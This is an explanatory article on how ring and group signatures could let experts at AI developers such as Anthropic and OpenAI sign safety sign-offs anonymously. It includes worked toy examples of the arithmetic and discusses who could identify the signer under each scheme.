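# Ring signatures and anonymous safety sign-offs at AI developers: who can identify the signer, and who should

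## What is a safety sign-off, and from whom might its signer be hidden?

A safety sign-off is a statement, by a person or body at or acting for an AI developer, that a model's risk assessment is adequate or that the company may deploy the model. Some sign-offs name the person responsible, while others come from a committee or the company as a whole. Cryptography allows an option between these two, where a reader can check that someone in a known set of people signed a statement without learning who. One such tool is a ring signature. The signer can choose the set without asking the others in it, and no authority can later identify the signer from the signature.

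No AI developer has announced that it uses ring signatures for safety sign-offs. Whether using them would make sense depends on who approves what at the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and on who gets to read the evidence.

### Who approves what at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure for the Claude models. It is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and some that only Anthropic's staff use.

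Staff experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and thin evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to carry out the policy. They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.

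After approving a report, they promptly send it to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have the power to elect directors and, over time, to appoint a majority of them. Ordinarily, the Board and the Trust only receive notice, but both must explicitly approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its own models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway.

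More people read the report than approve it. Anthropic commits to sharing the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. The public gets a redacted version, and the company discloses each redaction. Anthropic lets its internal readers check the public version and raise concerns if they think it omits too much for an outsider to judge the company's conclusions.

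Among developers whose rules are public, those 200 or more readers are the most natural candidates for a ring, because they have seen the full evidence and most of them presumably have no part in the decision. But a ring signature needs a list of members, and Anthropic promises only a minimum number of readers, not a published list of them.

The offices in this procedure are fairly stable, but the rules around them change more often. The commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of the policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026, and the 29 April version gave the Trust the power to request external review of a Risk Report (Anthropic 2026, version history). A signed statement that "the assessment meets the policy" would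 therefore have to specify which version it refers to.

### Who approves what at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates advice from decision. The advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group receives a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If a model may cross a danger threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones.

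The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. Leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the Board can reverse a decision.

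OpenAI promises no equivalent of Anthropic's 200 readers. Its employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An outsider who saw an anonymous endorsement from "an OpenAI employee" could not assume that the signer had read more than a summary.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, deals with the law. In it, the company commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The framework also makes two legal entities responsible for compliance: OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's frontier AI statute, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union's code of practice. A regulator who wants to know which individual judged the risk acceptable has to look beyond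 these entities, to the chief executive or the designated person.

Some of this may soon be out of date. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Financial Times had just reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The old framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger levels.

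Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. If that becomes the rule, someone will have to judge these documents while a model is still in training, and sign-offs will become more frequent than product launches.

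### Decisions, endorsements and objections

Neither company's approval procedure calls for a cryptographic signature, but one might fit some of the statements people make during the process. Here, an endorsement is a signed statement by someone who agrees with a safety finding but does not make the approval decision. An objection is a signed statement that a safety finding, its publication or the process behind it is wrong.

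| Statement | Example at Anthropic | Example at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report | The chief executive or a designated person approves a deployment and accepts the remaining risk |
| Endorsement | A staff expert comments that the draft's reasoning holds | The Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment |
| Objection | A reader of the unredacted report thinks the public version omits something important | An employee reports a suspected breach of the framework |

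The written rules already identify the office that makes a decision, so there is very little to hide about who makes it. Suppose Anthropic replaced its two approvals with a single ring signature, and the ring consisted of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A reader would learn that one of the two had signed, but the policy requires both, so the signature would prove less than the policy requires while concealing almost nothing. Executives also announce some decisions under their own names. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in a personal essay (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

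Endorsements leave more room for anonymity because they bind nobody. Their value depends on what the endorser knows and how free the endorser was to disagree. Some endorsers are already named. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists two internal reviewers beside its four authors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives its view as a group. The company commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, without any mention of how individual members voted.

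An endorsement can also cover less than a whole model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the threat modelling is sufficient. A specialist might sign the first of these and have no opinion on the second. The report also has a section for Claude's own review of the risk assessment, but that review is not an endorsement in the sense used here, because no person vouches for it.

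An expert has more reason to fear signing an objection than an endorsement, which pleases the people who want to launch. An objection may delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months. But some objections can be checked without knowing who made them. If an employee shows that a safety test ran with the wrong settings, anyone with access can check the settings. At Anthropic, critical comments on a draft go to the Board and the Trust along with the report, so the two approvers cannot withhold them. The policy does not specify whether those comments carry names. Both companies also let staff raise concerns outside the drafting process, and Anthropic accepts such reports anonymously.

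### Four audiences

Calling a signer anonymous doesn't specify whom the signer is hidden from. A sign-off at an AI developer has four relevant audiences, which differ in what they already know and in what they can do with the signer's name.

A company can hide a signer from the public without cryptography. An expert may want to stay anonymous to avoid harassment, unwanted press attention or interest from foreign intelligence services. Anthropic lists the personal privacy of individuals among its reasons for redacting a Risk Report, so it could remove a reviewer's name from the public version while 200 employees could still read the name in the full version. Outsiders would then have to take the company's word that there was a reviewer at all.

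Management is a harder audience to hide from. It receives the statement, makes the decision, and has a say over pay and promotion. At OpenAI, the people who receive the Safety Advisory Group's advice also choose whether a member serves another year. A member who finds the safeguards insufficient just before a launch might reasonably take that into account. Management also runs the computers and message systems employees would use to make and send a signature, so it has ways to identify a signer that don't depend on the mathematics.

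A signer might also want to be hidden from the other members of the set, who sat in the same meetings and often know who holds which opinion. Some experts would not mind an executive knowing of their criticism but would rather keep it from the teammate whose evaluation they criticise. Others would want their colleagues, but not the public, to know who signed. A plain ring signature hides the signer from the other members too, so these experts would need a different scheme or an added mechanism.

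Unlike the other parties, a regulator or court can order a company to produce records and a person to testify. A signed memo in the company's archive would give an investigator the signer's name, but if the sign-off exists only as a ring signature, the company may have no name to give. This anonymity protects an employee who reported wrongdoing, but it also hinders an investigator who wants to know who called a model safe before it did serious harm.

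Information can pass between these audiences. A court can usually obtain what management knows, so a signer who wants to stay hidden from a court must generally stay hidden from management too. If 200 colleagues know who signed, any of them can tell an executive or a journalist. Anonymity towards the public alone is easy and common, but staying hidden from a court requires that nobody except the signer has information, in any form, that reveals who signed. A ring signature is meant to meet this far stronger requirement.

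### Keys and ordinary signatures

All the schemes that could serve here start from key pairs. A person's software picks a very large random number, the private key, and keeps it secret. It then uses the private key to compute a second number, the public key. This computation is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to reverse it with ordinary computers, so the person can publish the public key without revealing the private one.

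A digital signature is a number, or a pair of numbers, that only the holder of the private key can feasibly compute for a given text and that anyone with the public key can check. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a scheme for this, illustrated below with numbers small enough to follow by hand. All powers are of 2, and "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. Powers of 2 mod 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents count mod 11.

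1. Alice, a safety researcher, has the private key x = 7. Her public key is y = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.
2. To sign a statement, she picks a fresh secret number, k = 3, and computes r = 2³ mod 23 = 8.
3. She puts r and the text of the statement through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short number that nobody can predict without running it. Suppose the result is c = 4.
4. She computes s = k + c·x = 3 + 28 = 31, which is 9 mod 11. Her signature is the pair (8, 9).
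5. A reader recomputes c from r and the text, and then tests whether 2ˢ equals r·yᶜ mod 23. Here 2⁹ gives 6, and 8·13⁴ also gives 6, so the signature is valid.

The test works because 2ˢ = 2ᵏ⁺ᶜˣ = 2ᵏ · (2ˣ)ᶜ = r · yᶜ. The secret k masks x inside s, so the reader never learns x. Alice must never use the same k for two statements, or a reader could solve for both k and x. If somebody alters a word of the statement, the hash changes and the test fails. In real systems the private key typically has around 77 digits, too many to guess.

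A valid signature proves that someone with Alice's private key signed exactly this text. It does not prove that Alice read the risk assessment carefully, that nobody pressured her, or even that the number 13 belongs to her. Another source, such as a company directory, has to establish that the number is hers.

Engineers also use the word "attestation" for machines. In hardware attestation, a chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with its own private key. A reader who trusts the manufacturer learns that a genuine chip loaded that exact software. This could confirm that a developer ran the evaluation code it describes in a report. But a person has to judge whether those were the right tests and whether the results justify a launch, and attest to that judgement.

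An ordinary signature identifies Alice to everyone who can check it, because the test in step 5 uses her public key. A company using ordinary signatures can therefore hide a signer only by withholding the signature. For example, Anthropic could collect signed endorsements from thirty experts, store them with the Responsible Scaling Officer and publish only the count. Management would then know every name, but outsiders would know none and could not verify the count. The test for a ring signature instead uses a list of public keys, and it succeeds if the owner of any one of them signed.

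## How does a ring signature prove that someone in a set signed?

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) named ring signatures and introduced them with a story. Bob, a cabinet member in the fictional country of Lower Kryptonia, wants to tell a journalist something embarrassing about the Prime Minister. He wants the journalist to be certain that the source is a cabinet member, without learning which one.

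An ordinary signature made with Bob's own key would identify him. He could send the message unsigned through an anonymiser, a service that strips out everything that identifies the sender, but the journalist would have no reason to think it came from the cabinet. A group signature, an older kind of anonymous signature, would require the other ministers to help set up the group. The group would also have a manager who could identify Bob later, and the Prime Minister might control the manager.

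Bob collects the other cabinet members' public keys, adds his own, and makes a ring signature over the list. The journalist can check the signature and print it for readers to check too. If a judge later orders the journalist to hand over the signed message, it won't help anyone find Bob. He still sends it through an anonymiser, because a ring signature doesn't hide the computer or account it came from. The signature proves that a minister vouched for the story, but not that its claims about the Prime Minister are true.

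Rivest and his colleagues credit the basic idea to a 1994 paper by Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, which used different terms. Rivest's group contributed a fast method that works with keys people already have.

### The original construction

The 2001 method uses RSA keys. An RSA public key consists of a very large number n and an exponent e. Anyone can compute xᵉ mod n from a number x, but only the key's owner, who knows the prime factors of n, can feasibly recover x from the result. Each ring member i therefore has a function gᵢ that anyone can compute but only that member can reverse. Because the members' values of n differ, the method first extends every gᵢ to work on strings of the same length, b bits, where b is somewhat larger than the number of bits in the longest n.

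It also needs a hash function h and a cipher E. The cipher uses a key k to scramble a b-bit string, and anyone who knows k can unscramble it. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Applying ⊕ twice with the same string restores the original.

Suppose Alice, the safety researcher from the earlier example, now has an RSA key and belongs to a ring of r people. She signs a statement m as follows:

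1. She hashes the statement to get a cipher key, k = h(m).
2. She picks a random b-bit string v, the "glue value".
3. For every non-signer i, she picks a random string xᵢ and computes yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ). This takes only the public keys.
4. One y is still missing, her own. She finds it by solving the ring equation: Eₖ(yᵣ ⊕ Eₖ(yᵣ₋₁ ⊕ … Eₖ(y₁ ⊕ v) …)) = v.
5. She runs her own function backwards on that y to get her own x. This is the only step that takes a private key.
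6. She publishes the list of public keys, v, and all the x values.

The equation starts with v, combines it with y₁, and encrypts the result, then repeats this step with each remaining y in the list. After the last member, the result must be v again, which makes the chain a ring. Alice solves the equation by working from both ends. She encrypts forwards from v until she reaches her own place in the list, and decrypts backwards from v until she reaches it from the other side. The ⊕ of the two resulting strings is the y she needs.

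A reader computes every yᵢ from the published xᵢ, hashes the statement to get k, and checks that the calculation around the ring starts and ends at v. The check treats all members alike, so the reader can't tell from it where Alice closed the ring.

The scheme needs the cipher because simpler ways of combining the y values can be forged. Rivest and his colleagues first tried ⊕ alone. In a large enough ring, a forger without any private key can run the public functions forwards on many random inputs, then use linear algebra to select a combination that hits the target. Ordinary addition is even worse. If the RSA exponent is 3, every y is essentially a cube, and any whole number is the sum of nine cubes, so a forger would need a ring of only nine people. The cipher prevents both attacks because a change to one y scrambles everything after it.

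### A ring of three, worked by hand

Unlike RSA keys, the Schnorr keys described earlier have no function that the owner can run backwards. Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki (2002), in *1-out-of-n Signatures from a Variety of Keys*, found a way to use them in a ring. Their scheme is essentially a circle of Schnorr signatures in which each member's hash value comes from the previous member's step. It needs no cipher, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

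This example again uses powers of 2 mod 23, with exponents counted mod 11. Alice still has private key 7 and public key 13. She wants to endorse a safety finding in a ring with two colleagues, Ben and Carla.

| Member | Private key | Public key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | 3 | 2³ mod 23 = 8 |
| Alice | 7 | 2⁷ mod 23 = 13 |
| Carla | 5 | 2⁵ mod 23 = 9 |

Let the number 5 stand for the text of the endorsement. Each member has a challenge e and a response s. With that member's public key y, these give a number R = 2ˢ · yᵉ mod 23. The next member's challenge is a hash of the statement and R, for which this example uses (5 + R) mod 11. After Carla, the circle returns to Ben. Alice proceeds as follows:

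1. She picks a secret random number, her nonce, which happens to be 6. At her own place R is 2⁶ mod 23 = 18, so Carla's challenge is (5 + 18) mod 11 = 1.
2. She makes up a random response for Carla, 2. That gives R = 2² · 9¹ mod 23 = 13, so Ben's challenge is (5 + 13) mod 11 = 7.
3. She makes up a random response for Ben, 9. That gives R = 2⁹ · 8⁷ mod 23 = 3, so her own challenge is 5 + 3 = 8.
4. She now needs a response that turns the challenge 8 into the 18 she started from. Using her private key, she computes 6 − 7·8 = −50, which is 5 mod 11.

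The signature consists of Ben's challenge, 7, and the three responses 9, 5 and 2. A reader starts with Ben and goes round once:

| Member | Challenge | Response | R | Next challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Alice | 8 | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 13 | 7 |

The last challenge equals the first, so the ring closes and the signature is valid. If somebody changes the statement from 5 to 6, the last challenge is 9 instead of 7, and the check fails.

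These numbers are too small to be secure. Anyone could find Alice's private key by trying all 11 possibilities, and the toy hash is easy to reverse. A real scheme also hashes the list of public keys along with the statement, so nobody can later add or remove a name unnoticed.

### Why an outsider cannot forge a signature

An outsider with no private key can try to forge a signature by making up numbers. Suppose she sets Ben's challenge at 4 and gives everyone the response 1. Going round the ring, she gets the challenges 9, 0 and 7. The last one should have been 4, so the forgery fails. In the toy ring, she would succeed about once in 11 attempts. With numbers of realistic size, the chance per attempt is about one in 10⁷⁷.

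Alice doesn't need luck, because she fixes R at her own place first and computes her response after seeing her challenge. Only someone who knows a private key can do this. To see why, suppose a forger could fix R = 18 at Alice's place and then answer any challenge. The right response is 5 for the challenge 8 and 7 for the challenge 3. From these two answers, anyone can compute (5 − 7)/(3 − 8) mod 11, which is 7, Alice's private key. A forger who could reliably answer at Alice's place could therefore work out her key.

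Abe and his colleagues build their security proof on this argument. They run a hypothetical forging program twice, changing one hash value between the runs, and extract some member's private key from the two results. A fast forging program would therefore give a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, which cryptographers believe does not exist for ordinary computers and well-chosen keys. The proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, a common idealisation in this field.

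The extended version of *How to Leak a Secret* gives a similar proof for the RSA scheme. A forged ring must contain a gap between two neighbouring encryptions that the forger can close only by running some member's function backwards. The proof places a random RSA problem in that gap, so a forger who completes the ring also solves the problem.

These proofs leave at least two ways to mislead a reader. A thief who steals Ben's private key can sign as a member of any ring that includes Ben. An outsider can also make a ring that includes herself. For example, someone at a rival company could add her own public key to those of 200 Anthropic employees and sign an objection to a Risk Report. The signature would be valid because one of those 201 people did sign. Abe and his colleagues explicitly don't count this as forgery. A reader therefore has to check that every key on the list belongs to someone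 whose word would matter, since any unknown key could be the signer's.

### Nobody can revoke the anonymity

Alice started with the nonce 6. If Ben had signed with the nonce 8 and happened to make up the responses 5 for Alice and 2 for Carla, he would have produced the same signature. Carla would also have produced it with the nonce 7 and the matching responses for Alice and Ben.

These three explanations are also equally likely. Whoever signs makes three random choices, a nonce and two responses, each from 11 possibilities. That gives 11 · 11 · 11 = 1,331 ways to run the procedure, each producing a different valid signature. For any valid signature, Ben, Alice and Carla each have exactly one run that would produce it. Each of them would therefore produce this signature with probability 1/1,331, so a reader cannot learn from it which of them signed.

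The same reasoning applies to the RSA version. For a given statement and glue value, the ring equation has (2ᵇ)ʳ⁻¹ solutions, because r − 1 of the strings can be chosen freely and the equation then determines the last one. The signing procedure picks each solution with equal probability, no matter who signs.

Cryptographers call this unconditional anonymity, because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. An investigator with unlimited computing power could work out all three private keys and would then find three nonces, 8, 6 and 7, but couldn't tell which one the signer had used. A court order forcing all three to hand over their keys wouldn't identify the signer either. If the investigator already suspects Alice because she complained at a meeting, the signature neither strengthens nor weakens that suspicion.

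The missing information can't be added later either. After an accident, a company that regrets using plain ring signatures can change the scheme for future sign-offs, but the old ones stay anonymous unless other evidence identifies the signer. Even a confession is hard to verify. Alice could reveal that her nonce was 6, but Ben could just as well produce his 8 and claim that he signed. Rivest and his colleagues describe a variant that lets signers prove authorship later, if they prepare for it when they sign.

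Plain ring signatures also conceal whether two statements came from the same person, so five anonymous objections from the same ring may come from five experts or just one. Linkable ring signatures, a later variant, reveal when the same member has signed more than once. Threshold ring signatures prove that at least a given number of members signed.

The mathematical guarantee has two conditions that matter in practice. The first is that the made-up values are truly random. A computer usually generates "random" numbers by a formula from a short starting value, the seed. If the seed survives on Alice's laptop, an investigator might rerun the formula and see that it produced Ben's and Carla's responses but not Alice's. Rivest and his colleagues deliberately use this effect in a variant that lets the signer prove authorship later, and they point out that anonymity then holds only against attackers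 with limited computing power. Most real software has the same limit, so its anonymity is somewhat weaker than the theorem's.

The second condition is that the other keys are genuine. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy-preserving signatures, Chator, Green and Tiwari (2025) describe a problem that Bender and colleagues raised in 2006. A malicious member could create a public key in a way that rules that member out as the signer. Each such key leaves fewer people who could have signed. If an employer issued 200 keys and 199 were dummies, a signature from the ring would identify the one real person. Bender and colleagues therefore proposed stricter definitions, under which a scheme must still protect the signer when some keys were created dishonestly, as long as the ring has at least two honest members.

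### Rings without consent

Alice never asked Ben or Carla for permission. She needed only their public keys, which they may have published for another purpose, such as signing email. They may not find out that they are in her ring until the signature appears, and they may disagree with the entire statement.

This makes a ring hard to prevent. A company that dislikes anonymous objections can forbid its staff to sign them, but it can't stop a signer from listing colleagues who obey the ban unless it keeps their public keys out of the signer's reach. A signer can't do the same with a group signature, because someone has to set up the group first and can refuse.

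The original scheme needs everyone in the ring to have a key of the RSA type. Abe and his colleagues' general construction lets some members have RSA keys and others Schnorr keys, of different lengths, and members can replace their keys whenever they like. Their worked example is a ring of two with one key of each kind. This flexibility helps a signer who has to use whatever keys her colleagues already have.

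A ring signature can also be useful with only two people in the ring. Suppose Alice signs a critical comment on a draft in a ring of herself and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then sends it to him. The officer knows that he didn't sign it, so it must be from Alice. But he can't prove this to the Board with the signature alone, because he could have made it himself. Rivest and his colleagues suggest this for companies that exchange draft contracts and don't want to be held to a draft later. In a safety review, it would let an expert speak under her own name to one person without leaving a signed statement that this person could use against her. It wouldn't stop the officer from telling people, or an email server from keeping a log.

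### Size and speed

In both schemes above, the signature grows with the ring, because every member needs a response. Chator and his colleagues give the signature size in the scheme of Abe and colleagues as 256 bits per member plus another 256, with keys on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The same arithmetic can be done on elliptic curves with shorter keys for the same strength. For a ring of 200 Risk Report readers at Anthropic, the signature would be about 6.4 kilobytes, compared with about 81 kilobytes for the 2001 scheme with 3,072-bit RSA keys. A reader also needs the list of public keys, unless it is already available in a directory.

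Signatures in newer designs grow much more slowly with the size of the ring. A signature in DualRing, a scheme from 2021, needs 1,024 bits plus 512 for each doubling of the ring, or about 620 bytes for 200 members. Checking it still takes work proportional to the ring's size, which Chator and his colleagues call a continuing obstacle for most ring signatures.

They also measured working software on an ordinary laptop. One program implements the linkable ring signature that the cryptocurrency Monero used before adopting a newer one.

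| Ring size | Time to sign | Time to check | Signature size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 7 ms | 6 ms | 2.1 KB |
| 1,024 | 206 ms | 204 ms | 66 KB |
| 32,768 | 6.6 s | 6.6 s | 2.1 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 188 s | 188 s | 67 MB |

A ring of 200 falls between the first two rows, at perhaps 40 milliseconds and 13 kilobytes. One of the group signatures in the same test scales far better, since it was 1,416 bytes and took about 3 milliseconds to check at every group size. But for a single company's experts, either kind is small and fast enough that size and speed shouldn't determine the choice.

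The quality of the software is a bigger concern. Another program in the test took more than two seconds to sign in a ring of 32, over 300 times as long as the Monero-style one. Chator and his colleagues could not compile an implementation of a linkable version of Abe and colleagues' scheme, and they describe the programs that did work as research code. A developer would probably have to pay for a careful implementation and an independent audit before any employee should risk their career by relying on the software.

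### After RSA and elliptic curves

An attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate private keys from RSA or elliptic-curve public keys, and then forge ring signatures in any member's place. The attacker still couldn't identify who made a genuine signature, because the anonymity of the two schemes above doesn't depend on that calculation being difficult. Encrypted messages, by contrast, can be stored now and read later. Linkable ring signatures are usually vulnerable too, because they carry a tag computed from the signer's private key. An attacker who recovered every member's private key could recompute the tags and see whose matched.

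Forging signatures may become possible even before quantum computers can do it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have not said which algorithms are affected. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

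Experts disagree about what this implies for the 256-bit curves that the compact ring signatures use. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes the agency's advice as a sign that these curves are broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the agency already recommended larger keys in 2025. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, one of the most common 256-bit curves. A company setting up ring signatures now would be unwise to use such a curve.

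An old signature can keep some value even if someone later breaks the elliptic curve it uses. If the Board received an endorsement in 2026 and kept a reliably dated copy, a forger using a method from 2030 can't have made it. Without such a record, nobody could tell the endorsement from a later fake.

Post-quantum ring signatures already exist and have become much smaller. Chator and his colleagues judged in early 2025 that post-quantum schemes were not yet efficient in both signature size and checking time. Three schemes in their comparison use lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and would need signatures of about 11, 17 and 33 kilobytes for a ring of 256. Later that year, Chiang, Damgård and colleagues reduced the size to 5 kilobytes in *Post-Quantum Threshold Ring Signature Applications from VOLE-in-the-Head*. That is less than the 8.2 kilobytes that Abe and colleagues'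 elliptic-curve scheme needs for the same ring.

In the new scheme, a member's public key is the result of encrypting a block of data with AES, the most widely used cipher, and the private key is the cipher key. The signature is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is "I know the private key for one of the public keys on this list." Chiang and colleagues compare signature sizes, in kilobytes:

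| Scheme | Relies on | 8 members | 64 members | 4,096 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiang and colleagues | AES | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Chiang and colleagues, linkable | AES | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Calamari, linkable | Maps between elliptic curves | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Falafl, linkable | Lattices | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| Raptor, linkable | Lattices | 10 | 81 | 5,161 |

Speed is no longer a problem either. Their threshold version takes about 12 milliseconds to create or check a signature in a ring of 8, and less than 50 milliseconds in a ring of 4,096.

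AI systems have also been looking for weaknesses in the cryptography behind these newer schemes, so far without practical damage. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a known attack on a version of AES shortened from ten rounds to seven 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs an impractical amount of data. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography, found by another Claude model, that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

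Moving to such a scheme would mean that the signer's anonymity is no longer unconditional, though. The proofs of Chiang and colleagues hide the signer behind strings that look random only to someone with limited computing power. An expert who worries about exposure decades from now might reasonably prefer an older scheme, even though its signatures may become forgeable.

A post-quantum ring would also be harder to improvise. Employees may well have RSA or elliptic-curve keys for other purposes, but hardly anyone has published the kind of key that Chiang and colleagues use. NIST, the US standards institute, has post-quantum standards for ordinary signatures and key exchange but not for ring signatures. Chator and his colleagues mention "universal" ring signatures that accept keys from any signature scheme, which could in principle solve this, but their tables give no size or speed for them.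 For now, colleagues would most likely have to create keys specially for a post-quantum ring before anyone could hide among them.

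## Who can identify the signer under each kind of scheme?

A plain ring signature hides the signer from the other members of the ring as well as from the public. If Alice signs in a ring with Ben and Carla, Ben's private key doesn't help him identify her. But he knows that he didn't sign, so he has two candidates, while a journalist has three. In a ring of 200 employees, each non-signer would have 199.

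A committee, or an investigator after an accident, can identify the signer only under a scheme in which someone holds extra information about them.

### Exact definitions of anonymity

Cryptographers define anonymity through a guessing game. Bender, Katz and Morselli, in *Ring Signatures* (2006), give this basic version:

1. A pool of people create their key pairs honestly, and an attacker receives all the public keys.
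2. The attacker may ask any of them to sign any statement, in any ring drawn from the pool, as often as desired.
3. The attacker picks a statement, a ring and two of its members. A secret coin flip decides which of the two signs.
4. The attacker sees the signature and guesses who made it.

An attacker who guesses at random which of two ring members signed will be right half the time. A scheme has basic anonymity if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. Bender and colleagues note that this definition is equivalent to one in which the attacker has to pick the signer out of the whole ring, although choosing between two people may look easier than finding one among 200.

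Bender and colleagues define a stronger game in which the attacker may add dishonestly created keys, like those described earlier, to the ring.

Bender and colleagues also consider a ring whose members want to attribute a signature to Alice. Her colleagues give the attacker their private keys and the random numbers they used to create those keys, while Alice keeps hers secret. A scheme resists this "attribution attack" if the attacker still can't tell whether the signer was Alice or a colleague who had created his key honestly. Bender and colleagues concede that Alice's refusal to hand over her key might look suspicious, but nobody could prove in court that she signed.

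Under the strongest of their definitions, anonymity against full key exposure, the attacker has Alice's private key too. This could realistically happen if the employer manages the laptops on which staff keep their keys. The hand-worked ring of three meets this definition, but linkable ring signatures usually don't. The definition still assumes that the attacker doesn't have the random numbers Alice used when signing, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds the seed that generated them on her laptop.

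### Group signatures and their opener

Chaum and van Heyst (1991) introduced an older kind of anonymous signature in *Group Signatures*. Only members of a group can sign, and a reader can't discover which member did, but somebody can "open" a signature to reveal the signer if necessary. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* illustrates this with an office printer that only one department should be able to use, without revealing who printed what. If somebody prints far too much, the director must be able to identify and bill them.

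One common design works as follows. Chator and colleagues give a simple version of it.

1. **Setup.** The group's manager creates one key pair for signing membership certificates and another for encryption. The two public keys together are the group's public key.
2. **Joining.** Alice picks a secret number x and computes z = f(x), where f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The manager signs z, which gives her a certificate, and notes in a register that z belongs to her.
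3. **Signing.** Alice encrypts z and her statement with the manager's encryption key. She attaches a zero-knowledge proof that she knows both the secret x behind the encrypted z and a valid certificate for it.
4. **Checking.** A reader checks the proof with the group's public key and doesn't need a list of members.
5. **Opening.** The manager decrypts z and looks it up in the register.

Alice can't encrypt Ben's z instead of her own, because she doesn't know his x and couldn't complete the proof without it. In the simplest designs, the manager picks every member's secret x, so the manager could sign as any member. Letting Alice pick her own x prevents this.

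Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003), reduced a long list of informal security requirements to two. Full anonymity is defined by the same kind of guessing game as anonymity for ring signatures. The attacker has every member's secret key and can have the manager open any signature except the one in question, but doesn't have the manager's opening key. Full traceability means that no coalition of members, even one that includes the whole group and has stolen the opening key, can produce a valid signature that fails to open or that opens to someone outside the coalition.

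Full anonymity therefore protects Alice from everybody except the opener, the party that holds the opening key. Libert and Joye write in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* that members have "no privacy at all" against this party. In the design above, each signature also contains the signer's encrypted identity. Someone could store the signatures now and read the names decades later if a quantum computer or a mathematical advance breaks the encryption. The plain ring signatures worked through earlier don't contain an encrypted identity.

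An opener controlled by management would defeat the purpose of an anonymous objection. Management could identify the objector by decrypting one number on its own computer, without anyone else noticing. If management promised to open signatures only after serious misconduct, she could not check that it kept the promise. Her objection would be much like a named memo to the people who decide on her promotion, except that she might believe she was anonymous and write more freely.

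A group signature run by the company is more useful for an endorser who wants to hide only from the public. Outsiders could verify that an enrolled reviewer had signed, which they can't do with a redacted name.

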